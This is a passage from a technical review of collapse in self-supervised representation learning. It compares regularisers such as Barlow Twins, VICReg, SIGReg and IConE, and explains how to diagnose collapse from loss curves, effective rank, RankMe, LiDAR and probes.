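Barlow Twins, the method from which VICReg took its covariance term, works on the correlations between the two views. Let Rᵢⱼ be the correlation over the batch between output i in one view and output j in the other. The loss is

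Σᵢ (1 − Rᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Rᵢⱼ², with the second sum over i ≠ j

The first sum asks each output to agree across views, and the second asks different outputs to be unrelated.

Correlations don't depend on scale, so the loss doesn't push the embeddings to shrink or grow. Bardes and colleagues point out that the embeddings can still shrink until they are constant to numerical precision, and that implementations handle this by adding a small positive number to the denominator. Every correlation of a collapsed encoder is then zero, and the loss is d, well above its minimum.

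The diagonal sum makes Barlow Twins sensitive to hard views in the same way as InfoNCE. An output that takes exactly opposite values in the two views has Rᵢᵢ = −1 and adds 4 to the loss, while a dead output adds 1. The simplified version that Simon, Knutins and colleagues solved pushes the raw cross-view covariance towards the identity matrix. For a linear encoder near W = 0, its loss is d − 2 Tr(W Cov(x, x′) Wᵀ) to leading order, so training escapes collapse only along directions in which the views vary together. VICReg's variance term doesn't require the views to vary together, because it is computed on each view separately.

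### Log-determinant terms

A third kind of regulariser, also known as a coding-rate term, uses the determinant of the covariance matrix:

−½ ln det( I + C/η ) = −½ Σᵢ ln( 1 + λᵢ/η )

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of C and η is a small constant. Suppose η = 0.01 and the embeddings have four dimensions with a total variance of 4. If each dimension has variance 1, the term is −9.2. If one has 3.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is −4.0.

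Because the term works on eigenvalues, it detects when embeddings stop varying along some direction, even if each output still varies. Scaling up the embeddings always lowers the term, so it has no minimum unless the embeddings are normalised or their total variance is capped.

### SIGReg

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) aim to replace the usual collection of tricks against collapse with one term. They train an encoder to predict the embedding of one view from that of another, and add sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg) to the loss. SIGReg pushes the whole distribution of embeddings towards a standard Gaussian, which has mean zero and variance one in every direction.

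At each step, SIGReg draws random unit vectors. For each vector a, it projects every embedding onto a, which leaves one number per input. It then computes the characteristic function of these numbers, φ(t), the average of exp(i t a·z) over the batch. For a standard Gaussian this function is exp(−t²/2), so the penalty is

∫ | φ(t) − exp(−t²/2) |² w(t) dt

averaged over the vectors, where w(t) is a weight that keeps the integral finite. If the projections onto all possible vectors are standard Gaussian, the embeddings are too. The cost grows only linearly with the batch size and the number of dimensions. A large vision transformer trained with LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe.

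Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because the later task is unknown. They prove that if embeddings have unequal variances, a regularised linear probe will be more biased on some task than it would be with equal variances. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that this result covers only the worst case, and that natural tasks have structure that can favour unequal variances.

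Close to its target, SIGReg resembles VICReg's two terms combined. According to *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026), the leading part of the penalty is proportional to the average of (aᵀAa)² over unit vectors a, where A is the covariance matrix minus the identity. This average equals

( 2‖A‖² + (Tr A)² ) / ( d(d+2) )

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. With 128 dimensions, losing one of them entirely gives 0.00018. Shrinking the variance of every dimension by 10% gives 0.01, about 55 times as much. SIGReg is therefore much more sensitive to overall shrinkage than to a few lost dimensions.

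### What it means to preserve information

Bardes and colleagues present decorrelation as a way to maximise the information content of the embeddings. If the embeddings are Gaussian, the log-determinant term ½ ln det(I + C/η) is exactly the mutual information between an embedding and a copy of it with added noise of variance η. For any other distribution it is only an upper bound, because a Gaussian has the most entropy for a given covariance, so raising it does not guarantee more information. VICReg and Barlow Twins also rely on the Gaussian assumption, since they control only variances and covariances.

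An encoder can meet all these criteria while its embeddings carry very little information. Suppose it maps every input to one of 129 equally spaced points in 128 dimensions, the corners of a simplex, and maps both views of an input to the same corner. Each embedding dimension can then have variance 1 and no correlation with any other, yet an embedding carries at most log₂ 129, or about 7, bits. SIGReg requires the embeddings to be Gaussian instead of assuming that they are, but projections of these corners onto a random vector look much like 129 draws from a Gaussian. Distinguishing the corners from a Gaussian would take batches far larger than 129.

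VICReg reduces this gap by computing its loss on a very wide layer. Removing correlations among many nonlinear functions of the representation also removes some dependence within the representation. Linear-probe accuracy was 55.9% when this layer had 256 outputs and 68.6% when it had 8,192.

A spread regulariser also can't detect which differences between inputs produce the spread. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* shows that SIGReg rules out low-rank embeddings, but because it constrains only their marginal distribution, the information that a context and its target share can still fall to zero. *H-JEPA* (2026) reports the opposite failure in learning from video, where the encoder gives all frames of a sequence the same embedding while embeddings of different sequences remain spread out. SIGReg doesn't detect this because it compares frames from different sequences. Every *H-JEPA* run that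 varied SIGReg's weight failed in this way, and larger weights only delayed the failure.

### Stationary at complete collapse

Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove that VICReg's terms and SIGReg are positive at collapse. A constant encoder therefore can't be a global minimum of their total loss but, as with InfoNCE, this does not show that training can leave a collapsed state. They also write that the gradient at collapse is strictly positive, which their lemmas do not show.

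If all embeddings in a batch are identical, a loss that doesn't depend on the order of the inputs gives each embedding the same gradient, which can move the cluster but not split it. For VICReg's terms, this gradient is zero because they depend only on differences from the batch average. For SIGReg, it is zero if the cluster is at the origin and otherwise pulls the cluster there. That pull could separate inputs as a side effect, because the resulting weight changes can affect each input differently, but the gradient is not directed at separating them.

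*Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) proves a similar result for a regulariser that adds noise to the embeddings and raises the entropy of the noisy embeddings. Each sample receives a random push along a collapsed direction. These pushes average to zero in expectation but do not cancel exactly in a finite batch, so here the noise might start an escape from collapse.

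### The restoring force near collapse

Real embeddings are never exactly identical, so the strength of the restoring force at a small spread matters more. Suppose the embeddings have mean zero and standard deviation s along one direction, and the two views have correlation ρ along it. The restoring force is the rate at which the loss falls as s grows.

- For InfoNCE with many negatives, the loss falls by ρs²/τ, so the force is 2ρs/τ.
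- For SIGReg, φ(t) is about 1 − t²s²/2. Putting this into the penalty with w(t) = exp(−t²/2) lowers it by 1.62 s², so the force is 3.24 s.
- For VICReg's variance term, the force is s/√(s² + ε). This is close to 1 until s falls to about √ε = 0.01, and about 100 s below that.
- For the log-determinant term, the force is s/(s² + η). It grows as s shrinks, peaks at s = √η and then falls in proportion to s.

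The table uses ρ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5 for InfoNCE, η = 0.0001, and a weight of 1 for every term.

| Spread s | InfoNCE | SIGReg | VICReg's variance term | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.71 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.0032 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00020 | 0.00032 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

If s grows at a rate equal to the force, it rises from 0.001 to 0.1 in 2.3 units of time with InfoNCE, 1.4 with SIGReg and 0.12 with VICReg's variance term.

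Bardes and colleagues give this reasoning for using the standard deviation. If the hinge used the variance itself, they write, its gradient would vanish as the embeddings approached their mean, and the embeddings would collapse. The calculation agrees about the gradient, because a hinge on the variance has a force of 2s. It does not follow that the embeddings collapse, since the pull between the two views also vanishes in proportion to s. With a weight of λ on the distance and μ on the hinge for each view, the loss near collapse changes by

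2λ(1 − ρ)s² − 2μs²

The embeddings spread whenever μ exceeds λ(1 − ρ), so with equal weights they spread if the two views have any positive correlation. Using the standard deviation in the hinge makes its coefficient 50 times larger, from 2μ to 100μ. The embeddings then spread even if the two views are exact opposites, provided λ is below 25μ. This assumes that the distance between views is averaged over outputs, as in VICReg's published code. The formula in the paper sums over outputs, which would make the pull between views 8,192 times stronger.

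The nearly constant force applies only when the variance of an individual output shrinks towards zero. Suppose instead that two outputs each keep a variance of 1 but become almost copies of each other. The direction that separates them has variance s² = 1 − r, where r is their correlation, and VICReg's hinge penalty is zero. The covariance term for the pair is r² = (1 − s²)², which gives a force of about 4s when s is small. So VICReg strongly resists complete collapse, but its resistance to dimensional collapse weakens as the variance along the collapsing direction shrinks, just as SIGReg's does.

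### Low-rank batches that SIGReg accepts

Das and Chaudhari tested how well SIGReg detects dimensional collapse. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to random subspaces of a 64-dimensional space and used gradient descent to minimise SIGReg within them. At the 5% level, the statistic did not reject any batch of rank 48 as a Gaussian sample, and it rejected 10% of those of rank 32.

Their explanation compares two sources of variation. If the embeddings fill r of d dimensions evenly, the variance of their projections differs across random vectors, with variance 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). Even for a true Gaussian, the measured variance differs between batches of size n, with variance about 2/n. With d = 64 and r = 48, the first figure is 0.010 and the second, at n = 256, is 0.008, so the missing dimensions are hard to distinguish from sampling noise. At n = 1,024 the second falls to 0.002, and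 SIGReg does reject these batches. Using more random vectors does not help, because neither figure depends on their number.

PolarReg treats the lengths and directions of embeddings separately. It compares the cosines between all pairs in a batch with the values expected for evenly spread directions. In batches of 256, evenly spread directions in 64 dimensions have an average squared cosine of 0.0156, while directions confined to 48 dimensions have at least 0.0170. The gap is about 11 times the standard deviation of the average between batches.

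PolarReg also drops the Gaussian's requirement that an embedding's length and direction be independent. The alignment loss works against this requirement because it is lower when images whose views disagree get short embeddings. On ImageNet-100, over three seeds, a linear probe reached 78.9% with SIGReg, 80.0% with the new terms including independence, and 81.0% with the new terms without independence. On the full ImageNet, PolarReg improved the final accuracy of VISReg, a LeJEPA variant, by 1.8 points.

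### Adding a regulariser to a contrastive loss

Most of this work does not use negatives, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues combine the regularisation terms with InfoNCE in an ablation. It uses the same small vision transformer, STL-10 images and patch-prediction loss as their batch-size test, with 200 epochs of training and five random seeds. The maximum possible effective rank is 256.

| Loss between views | Prediction loss | Regulariser | Effective rank | Linear probe |
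|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | SIGReg | 7.3 | 21.2% |
| Squared error | No | None | 20.0 | 17.3% |
| Contrastive | No | None | 166.0 | 41.8% |
| Contrastive | No | SIGReg | 89.3 | 49.5% |
| Contrastive | Yes | None | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| Contrastive | Yes | SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| Contrastive | Yes | VICReg's terms | 248.4 | 51.1% |
| Squared error | Yes | None | 164.5 | 38.7% |
| Squared error | Yes | SIGReg | 9.4 | 49.2% |

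Adding SIGReg to the contrastive loss raised accuracy by 7.7 points while nearly halving the effective rank. When the prediction loss was also included, the gain was 3.4 points, as reported in the earlier batch-size test. VICReg's terms produced almost the maximum rank but slightly lower accuracy than no regulariser. The gain from SIGReg therefore can't come from using more dimensions. It also provides no evidence about whether SIGReg prevents collapse, because the contrastive runs had not collapsed.

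The first row is odd because SIGReg trained alone ended far from its optimum, a standard Gaussian, which has an effective rank of 256 in 256 dimensions. Its weakness on low-rank batches does not explain this, because at rank 7 Das and Chaudhari's first figure is 0.28, far above the sampling noise of 0.004 for a batch of 512.

Embeddings trained with squared error and SIGReg stayed at a rank of 9.4. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the squared error pulled the embeddings together more strongly than SIGReg could push them apart at its weight of 0.05. The force calculation supports this explanation. Both forces are proportional to s, so their balance does not improve as the embeddings shrink. With the distance averaged over outputs, spreading the embeddings in all directions lowers the total loss only if 0.05 × 1.62 exceeds 2(1 − ρ). This requires a correlation ρ between views above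 0.96, and few features are that stable under random cropping.

LeJEPA multiplies the SIGReg statistic by the batch size, but the formula that Giakoumoglou and colleagues print does not. If they trained with the printed formula, a weight of 0.05 was about 500 times weaker than the same weight in LeJEPA. They report that a larger weight raised the rank but lowered accuracy.

The reported results conflict for the run with squared error, the prediction loss and no regulariser. According to the text and caption, it collapsed to a low effective rank, but the table lists a rank of 164.5, close to the contrastive runs. Either the table or the description must be wrong. The run with squared error alone, which had a rank of 20.0, is safer evidence that embeddings collapse under squared error without a regulariser.

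The prediction loss normally has a stop-gradient, which prevents training from moving the target towards the prediction. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues removed it, the model collapsed early in training, then recovered fully and reached 55.9%. They credit SIGReg with the recovery. But the run also had a contrastive loss, which can by itself bring a model out of near-collapse if the views vary together, and there was no matching run without SIGReg.

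Manna and colleagues regularise weights instead of embeddings. A penalty on the last layer alone raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet100 by more than one point and outperformed an earlier method that constrains every layer.

### Spread without useful features

In *LeAVJEPA*, Robson, Mentu and colleagues (2026) trained one encoder on video clips with sound, using SIGReg and squared distances between views. Without SIGReg, the standard deviation of the embeddings fell to about 0.0001. With SIGReg alone, it stayed near 1, but the encoder learned nothing useful.

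SIGReg also worked only within a narrow range of weights. At 0.03 and 0.05, linear probes reached roughly 65–70% on the training data. At 0.10 they stayed near 13% because the views of a clip no longer matched, even though the embeddings were as widely spread as before. Das and Chaudhari found similar sensitivity on ImageNet-100, where LeJEPA's accuracy varied by up to 7.7 points with the weight.

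Robson and colleagues got better results with harder views. When every view contained both sound and pictures, the linear probe reached 13.7% on test data after 30 epochs. When some views contained only sound and others only pictures, it reached 43.9%. The standard deviation of the embeddings was 0.98 and 0.99 respectively. These are single runs and the views were not adversarial, but they show that a spread regulariser can keep embeddings spread out when views are difficult to match.

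### Preventing collapse without a batch

All the terms so far measure spread within a batch, so they fail when the batch is tiny. A batch of one has no variance. This is a problem for three-dimensional medical scans, where one example can fill a graphics card's memory.

*IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) keeps a table with one trainable vector, or anchor, for each training example. One loss term pulls the two views of an example together, and another pulls each view towards the example's anchor. A third term, the regulariser, spreads the anchors out by penalising the squared cosine similarity of every pair whose similarity is positive. It is computed over the whole table at every step, regardless of which examples are in the batch.

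Even at collapse, when the encoder gives every input the same embedding, the anchors differ, so each embedding is pulled differently. The symmetry argument no longer applies, and the pull does not weaken as the spread shrinks.

On six sets of small medical volumes, Almpanakis and Kreshuk labelled each test example by its nearest neighbour. With batches of 4, IConE scored 63.6%, compared with 50.8% for VICReg and 49.9% for SimCLR. With batches of 64, IConE scored 62.5%, VICReg 59.1% and SimCLR 53.1%. IConE also trained stably with batches of one. Replacing its penalty on pairs of anchors with VICReg's terms or SIGReg, still applied to the whole table, changed accuracy by only one or two points.

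The default version compares all pairs of training examples, which takes a lot of memory. The paper estimates that 100,000 examples would need 759 gigabytes at a batch size of 64, compared with 9.6 gigabytes using VICReg's terms. It also acknowledges that standard methods may do better where very large batches are possible.

### Spread regularisers against an adversary

None of these experiments used an adversarial view, so it is still unknown whether a spread regulariser would have prevented ARIEL's collapse on Amazon-Photo. The linear model gives some reason to expect that it could have.

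In the earlier example of an input with 100 independent numbers, the first has variance 25 and the others 0.01 each. The attack still makes training reduce an untrained encoder's weight on the first number fastest. VICReg's variance term pushes the opposite way. Its gradient on each weight is proportional to the variance of the corresponding number, so it is 2,500 times larger for the first weight than for any other.

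Under the same approximation, with τ = 1 and only the adversarial pair in the loss, the variance term makes the first weight grow instead of shrink if the term's coefficient exceeds about 0.6. It then holds the spread near 1 while the contrastive loss shrinks the other 99 weights, which mostly help the attacker. Once those weights are small enough, the covariance between the views becomes positive and the encoder can learn normally. The approximation is less accurate for differences between embeddings this large, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

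If the views disagree on every feature, no such rescue is possible. For the feature that a hard view flips 70% of the time, the contrastive loss rises by 0.4 s² near collapse, but a variance term with weight 0.1 still holds the spread at about 0.12. The encoder avoids collapse but keeps a feature on which the views usually disagree, and its contrastive loss stays slightly above chance.

VICReg's terms do not constrain the average embedding, which is a problem when the contrastive loss uses cosine similarity, as ARIEL's does. Suppose 256 outputs each have a standard deviation of 1, so that embeddings lie about 16 from their average, and the average itself has length 160. Both of VICReg's terms can then be zero while any two embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, which leaves the contrastive loss near chance. SIGReg avoids this problem because it penalises an average away from zero.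 With VICReg's terms, the simplest fix is to rescale the embeddings to length one before applying the terms, and to use a target standard deviation of 1/√d. Bardes and colleagues tried this in VICReg itself, where it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

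## Reading collapse from training curves

When the loss includes negatives, its curve can help identify complete collapse, because a completely collapsed encoder has the same loss whatever the data.

### The loss at chance level

That value, the chance level ln(K+1), is 6.91 for ARIEL's 500-node samples. SimCLR with a batch of 256 images has 511 candidates in its softmax, so its chance level is 6.24. If the code splits those images across four graphics cards and each card contrasts only its own 64, there are 127 candidates and chance level drops to 4.84. Some code also sums the loss over anchors instead of averaging it, which raises the value. The safest way to find chance level is to run the loss function once on a batch of identical embeddings.

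A loss curve that stays flat near chance level can come from either a collapsed encoder or one with scattered embeddings, and its exact height can help tell them apart. The table gives the loss for a 500-node sample under four arrangements of the embeddings.

| Arrangement of the embeddings | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 6.91 | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Scattered at random in 128 dimensions, partners no closer than others | 6.92 | 6.95 | 7.30 |
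| Two equal clusters at opposite points, both views of a node in the same one | 6.23 | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Partners identical, all other pairs perpendicular | 4.91 | 3.60 | 0.04 |

Scattered embeddings have a loss above chance because some negatives happen to lie close to the anchor, and a low temperature τ gives those negatives extra weight. The excess is about 1/(2dτ²) in d dimensions, which is easy to see at τ = 0.1 but too small to distinguish from noise at τ = 0.5.

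The last row shows roughly how low the loss can go. At τ = 0.5, even perfect matching gives a loss of about 4.9, so a loss of 5 is close to the best possible, though it would be poor at τ = 0.1.

A plateau about 0.69, or ln 2, below chance is consistent with the two-cluster arrangement. The exponential of the loss is the number of equally likely candidates that would give the same loss, so a loss of 6.23 corresponds to about 508 candidates. The encoder has ruled out half the candidates and can't narrow them further. The two-cluster arrangement is one of the stationary solutions that Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón found for InfoNCE. At τ = 0.5 the drop is a third of the distance to perfect matching, so it is easy to mistake for good progress.

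Other arrangements of the embeddings have the same loss. If every positive is 0.34 more similar to its anchor than every negative, the loss at τ = 0.5 is also 6.23, and the embeddings may use all their dimensions. A histogram of the similarities between random pairs shows whether the embeddings have collapsed into two clusters, because two clusters produce one peak near 1 and another near −1.

### When the loss is above chance

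Suppose that embeddings have nearly collapsed and a hard view has a similarity of 0.95 to its partner, while the negatives have 0.97. At τ = 0.5 and with 998 negatives, the loss is

ln( 1 + 998 × exp(0.02/0.5) ) = 6.95

which is 0.04 above chance. The true partner ranks below an average negative, so the encoder would do better by giving every input the same embedding.

The loss is only this simple to read when all the similarities are close together. In the table above, the scattered embeddings have a loss of 7.30 at τ = 0.1 although positives and negatives are equally similar to the anchor on average. A loss below chance, however, guarantees that positives are on average more similar to their anchors than negatives are, because the loss can never be less than ln(K+1) − [K/((K+1)τ)] × (s⁺ − s̄). The gap s⁺ − s̄ is therefore worth logging, and it takes almost no extra compute once the code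 has computed the similarities.

### Separate curves for the ordinary and the hard pair

Methods with an adversarial view usually train on a weighted sum of losses, which is hard to interpret alone. If ARIEL's growing weight ε₁ starts at 1 and the encoder collapses at once, both losses stay at 6.91, but the total rises from 13.8 to 18.0 over 100 epochs because ε₁ grows. The total can also rise in a run that learns. If both losses fall from 6.91 to 5.5 over those 100 epochs, the total rises from 13.8 to 14.4.

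The total becomes useful again once the curves are separate. A constant encoder has a total of (1 + ε₁) × 6.91, since ARIEL's information penalty is zero at collapse. Whenever the measured total is above this value, a constant encoder would have a lower loss than the current encoder.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the gap was 0.02 for the ordinary pair and −0.03 for the adversarial pair. At τ = 0.5 the two losses would be 6.87 and 6.97. With ε₁ = 1 their sum is slightly above twice chance level, and with ε₁ = 0.5 the weighted total is slightly below its chance level. Differences this small don't show on an ordinary plot, so it helps to plot each loss minus its chance level.

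Feng and colleagues' published curves for Amazon-Photo show the ordinary contrastive loss, which the growing ε₁ can't inflate. They do not state in the text where the unregularised run plateaued, which would narrow down what happened. A plateau at 6.91 would mean the encoder had not learned to match even the ordinary views, and one near 6.2 would suggest two clusters. They also did not plot the adversarial loss, which would show whether the hard pair was above chance when the run got stuck.

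### Triplet losses

At complete collapse, the hinge triplet loss equals its margin. Many engineers replace the hinge with a smooth version, ln(1 + eˣ), where x is the positive distance minus the negative distance. *Individual common dolphin identification via metric embedding learning* (2019) used this version to train a network to recognise individual dolphins. At collapse x is 0, so the smooth loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

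With hard triplets, the loss usually starts above these values and falls towards them as the embeddings contract, so an early fall that levels off at exactly these values is a warning sign of collapse.

A triplet loss can also stay flat while the network improves. Hermans and colleagues warn that this can happen under hard mining, because the network gets new hard cases as soon as it learns the old ones. In one of their successful runs, with the batch-hard loss and a margin of 0.2, the loss looked flat for long stretches while the network improved. It fell clearly only after 15,000 updates, when they began to lower the learning rate.

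They recommend watching three other things: the share of triplets with a nonzero loss (active triplets), the lengths of the embeddings, and the distances between all pairs in the batch. They plot the minimum, maximum and three percentiles of the lengths and distances, and found the pairwise distances the most revealing. In a collapsed run, even the largest distance is close to zero. The share of active triplets is less reliable. According to *A Fair Classifier Embracing Triplet Collapse* (2023), a margin greater than the largest possible distance prevents convergence. The share then stays at 100% whatever the network learns.

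The number of candidates gives a rough idea of the risk of collapse before training starts. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) argues that training on the hardest triplets tends to cause collapse when a batch has far more samples than the embedding has dimensions. It cites two papers that both used 128 dimensions. Hermans and colleagues' networks trained well with batches of 72, while FaceNet's did not train well with much larger ones. This is weak evidence because the two papers used different data and networks, though the direction agrees with the calculations about nearest negatives above.

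### Standard deviation, alignment and uniformity

The loss depends only on similarities to the anchor, so it is a poor measure of how the embeddings fill the space. The easiest metric to add is the standard deviation of each embedding coordinate over a batch, which the SimSiam paper used to diagnose collapse. For embeddings of length one, the squares of the d coordinates add up to 1. If the embeddings spread evenly, each coordinate therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.088 for 128 dimensions and 0.022 for 2,048, while at complete collapse the standard deviation is 0.

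This curve does not detect outputs that vary together, and the two-cluster arrangement is an extreme case. Each coordinate flips between a value and its negative, so the typical standard deviation is still 1/√d, but the embeddings use only one dimension.

A low standard deviation can also be a false alarm. The average squared standard deviation is (1 − s̄)/d, where s̄ is the average similarity between random pairs. If all embeddings share a large common vector, as they do in many untrained networks, and s̄ is 0.99, the standard deviation is a tenth of its healthy value even if the remaining differences fill every dimension.

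Wang and Isola distinguished two properties, alignment and uniformity, that can be logged as numbers. Alignment is the average squared distance between positive pairs. Uniformity is the logarithm of the average of exp(−2 × squared distance) over random pairs, and lower values mean the embeddings are spread more evenly.

| Arrangement in 128 dimensions | Alignment | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 |
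| Two opposite clusters | 0 | −0.69 |
| Evenly spread, partners identical | 0 | −3.94 |

Alignment is the same in all three cases. Uniformity separates them but, like effective rank, can't reveal feature suppression.

Published uniformity values may not be directly comparable because definitions differ. *T-JEPA* (Thimonier, De Melo Costa and colleagues, 2024) reports a uniformity that rises from 0.94 to 11.38 as training improves. The paper reverses the sign, and its scale must also differ, because the usual formula can't exceed 4 in magnitude for embeddings of length one.

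### Effective rank, RankMe and LiDAR over time

Effective rank is 1 when the embeddings have collapsed to two clusters, so it shows this kind of collapse immediately. It can't exceed the number of embeddings used to calculate it, so a batch of 64 images gives at most 64 regardless of the encoder. Calculating it on a fixed set of several thousand held-out inputs avoids this problem and makes the curve smoother.

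RankMe, Garrido and colleagues' version of effective rank, does not subtract the average embedding. It therefore gives 1 at complete collapse, unless all the embeddings are zero. But a large common vector also lowers RankMe. Suppose 100-dimensional embeddings consist of a common vector of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, spread evenly over the other 99 dimensions. The centred effective rank is 99, but RankMe is about 20. If training shrinks only the common vector, RankMe rises even though the differences between the embeddings stay the same.

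The choice of layer also matters. Garrido and colleagues computed RankMe on the embeddings. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) used the representation, because public model collections rarely include the projection head. Both are available during training, and a fall in rank that appears only in the embeddings may be harmless, as with the linear heads that Cosentino and colleagues trained.

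LiDAR groups several views of each input, computes the covariance of the group averages, normalises it by the covariance within groups, and takes the effective rank of the result. A direction therefore counts only to the extent that it separates inputs better than it separates views of the same input. Almpanakis and Kreshuk tracked RankMe and LiDAR across batch sizes and found both far higher for IConE than for batch-dependent methods. On their three-dimensional scans, effective rank correlated strongly with accuracy.

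Like any effective rank, LiDAR ignores the overall size of the values it summarises, which here are ratios of between-group to within-group variance. An encoder whose output depended only on where the random crop fell would have small, nearly equal ratios in every direction, so its LiDAR score would be close to the maximum. The score also depends on which views make up a group. If a method trains on adversarial views but the engineer builds groups from random ones, the score does not measure how well the adversarial views match.

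Arputharaj and colleagues compared seven label-free metrics of quality with accuracy on six datasets, across 260 vision models. The most reliable was intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates the dimension of the data from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The reliability of every metric varied with the type of network and the training objective. They suggest that RankMe reliably detects a collapse in rank but doesn't capture quality well, because it counts every direction with high variance, useful or not. The study compares finished models, so it provides little evidence about how a curve behaves within one run.

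### A decline that most monitors missed

Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small LeJEPA encoders on simulated images. The simulator generated each image from three known factors, two shape coordinates and an energy value, and the two views of an image were separate renderings with the same factors. At each checkpoint within a run, Kakati measured how well linear readouts could recover the factors.

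In nine of ten runs, the readouts improved, then abruptly worsened and did not return to their peak. Over the same epochs, the loss continued to fall and RankMe rose. The declining runs scored better than comparable runs without a decline on eight of eleven label-free signals, at every checkpoint after the decline began. Standard change-detection methods did little better. The best combination raised an alarm within ten epochs of the onset in 9 of 26 declines, and also gave false alarms. The checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe was always at or after the onset.

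RankMe rose in all 13 runs that Kakati checked in detail, and in 11 of them after subtracting the average, so most of the rise was real. The encoders used more dimensions but had lost one particular combination of the factors, which means they lost features without collapsing. The decline disappeared when the two views shared only some of the shape coordinates, which suggests that identical factors in both views made the task so easy that the encoder did not keep everything it had learned.

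The evidence comes from one simulator, small networks and a simplified recipe. It is also not direct evidence about InfoNCE, because an encoder with SimCLR's loss never moved away from its starting point on these images. A masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of the image, did not decline.

One version of LiDAR, which Kakati had computed by mistake, did flag most of the declines. Its groups contained images with the same energy and different shapes, so building them required knowing the factors in advance. But the score rose during the decline, so anyone reading it as a measure of quality would have mistaken the decline for progress.

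### Gradient norm and probes

The gradient vanishes both at complete collapse and when the network has solved the task, so its size has to be read alongside the loss. When the gradient is tiny, a loss at chance level points to collapse, while a loss near zero points to a task that has become too easy. The size of the weight updates can't be used instead, because Adam keeps them large even when the gradient is tiny.

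A gradient of exactly zero in a whole layer suggests units that output zero for every input, as may have happened on Amazon-Photo. Counting these units takes a single forward pass.

A probe uses labels, so it measures what the other curves can't. Running a linear probe at every checkpoint is slow. Li and colleagues report about 16 hours for a linear probe on ImageNet and about 10 minutes for a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour classifier also gives the same result every time.

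Probe accuracy should be compared with the untrained network's accuracy, not with chance. The completely collapsed network of Hua and colleagues still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing, because the layer before the collapsed outputs retained some information. A probe also tests only one task, and Almpanakis and Kreshuk note that a collapsed representation might do well on a particular probe while carrying little other information.

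### Slow starts

A slow start and a collapse can look the same for thousands of steps. Networks often learn their embedding dimensions one at a time, so a loss curve with repeated plateaus and drops is normal.

In the linear model, the drop in the loss below chance grows exponentially while the weights are small, which suggests plotting the drop on a logarithmic scale to tell whether a run on the first plateau is learning. Suppose the loss is below chance by 0.0001 after 200 steps, 0.001 after 400 and 0.01 after 600. Rounded to two decimals, the losses are 6.91, 6.91 and 6.90. On a logarithmic scale, the three drops lie on a straight line that, if extended, reaches 0.1 at step 800. In a stuck run, the line is flat or falls.

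The loss needs to be in full precision, because half-precision numbers near 6.9 are about 0.004 apart, which is too coarse to show the first two drops. Measuring the loss on the same held-out batch each time removes most of the noise. With an adversarial view, the quantity to plot is the ordinary gap plus ε₁ times the hard gap, since that sum determines whether small weights grow.

### Losses near zero

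A contrastive loss near zero rules out complete collapse, but it can still mean that learning has stopped. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* explains how this happens with small batches. Once the positive scores far above every negative, its softmax probability is close to 1 and the gradient vanishes. Rounding error makes this worse because the useful differences are tiny compared with the numbers subtracted to get them.

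To monitor this, the paper proposes the effective sample size, 1/(K Σ wⱼ²), where K is the number of candidates and wⱼ is each candidate's share of the softmax. It is close to 0 when one candidate has nearly all the weight and 1 when all have equal weight. In the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, it fell from 0.06 to 0.05 for SimCLR as the loss saturated. Complete collapse gives exactly 1, and values near 1 are supposed to be healthy, so this curve has to be read alongside the loss.

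The paper's alternative loss, FlatNCE, equals 1 by construction and only its gradient changes, so anyone who trains with it has to log the ordinary InfoNCE loss separately.

Recomputing the loss with many more negatives distinguishes saturation from a solved task. Across the paper's checkpoints, the information estimate correlated with accuracy (0.65) when computed with a very large pool of negatives, but showed no clear link to accuracy when computed from the training batch.

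A low loss can also come from an encoder learning a shortcut. Robinson and colleagues trained seven encoders on photographs of objects, each overlaid with copies of a handwritten digit. The encoders with lower loss recognised the digits better and the objects worse. Detecting this requires probing for several different features.

### Losses that fall because of collapse

In methods that predict one embedding from another with a squared error and no negatives, a sudden fall in the loss towards zero in the first steps is a warning of collapse, the reverse of the usual reading.

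In joint-embedding predictive methods, a rising loss can be the first sign of recovery from collapse. Thimonier and colleagues saw this in T-JEPA, which learns from tables by predicting the embeddings of hidden columns. Its loss dropped close to zero within a few iterations, then later rose as the network escaped collapse. On the Jannis dataset, the average distance between embeddings was 5.8 at the start, 3.9 after 20 epochs and 54 after 40. When they retrained I-JEPA, the image method on which T-JEPA builds, its loss followed the same path. Without an extra trainable input that they call a regularisation token, T-JEPA's loss never rose again on Jannis.

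De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, compared T-JEPA with a version whose predictor, the part that makes the prediction, starts close to copying its input. Averaged over one group of settings on two datasets, the results at the end of training were:

| Method | Final loss | Effective rank, start to end | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-JEPA | 0.000 | 7.1 to 4.2 | 28.2% |
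| T-JEPA with the modified predictor | 0.457 | 6.8 to 12.5 | 43.3% |

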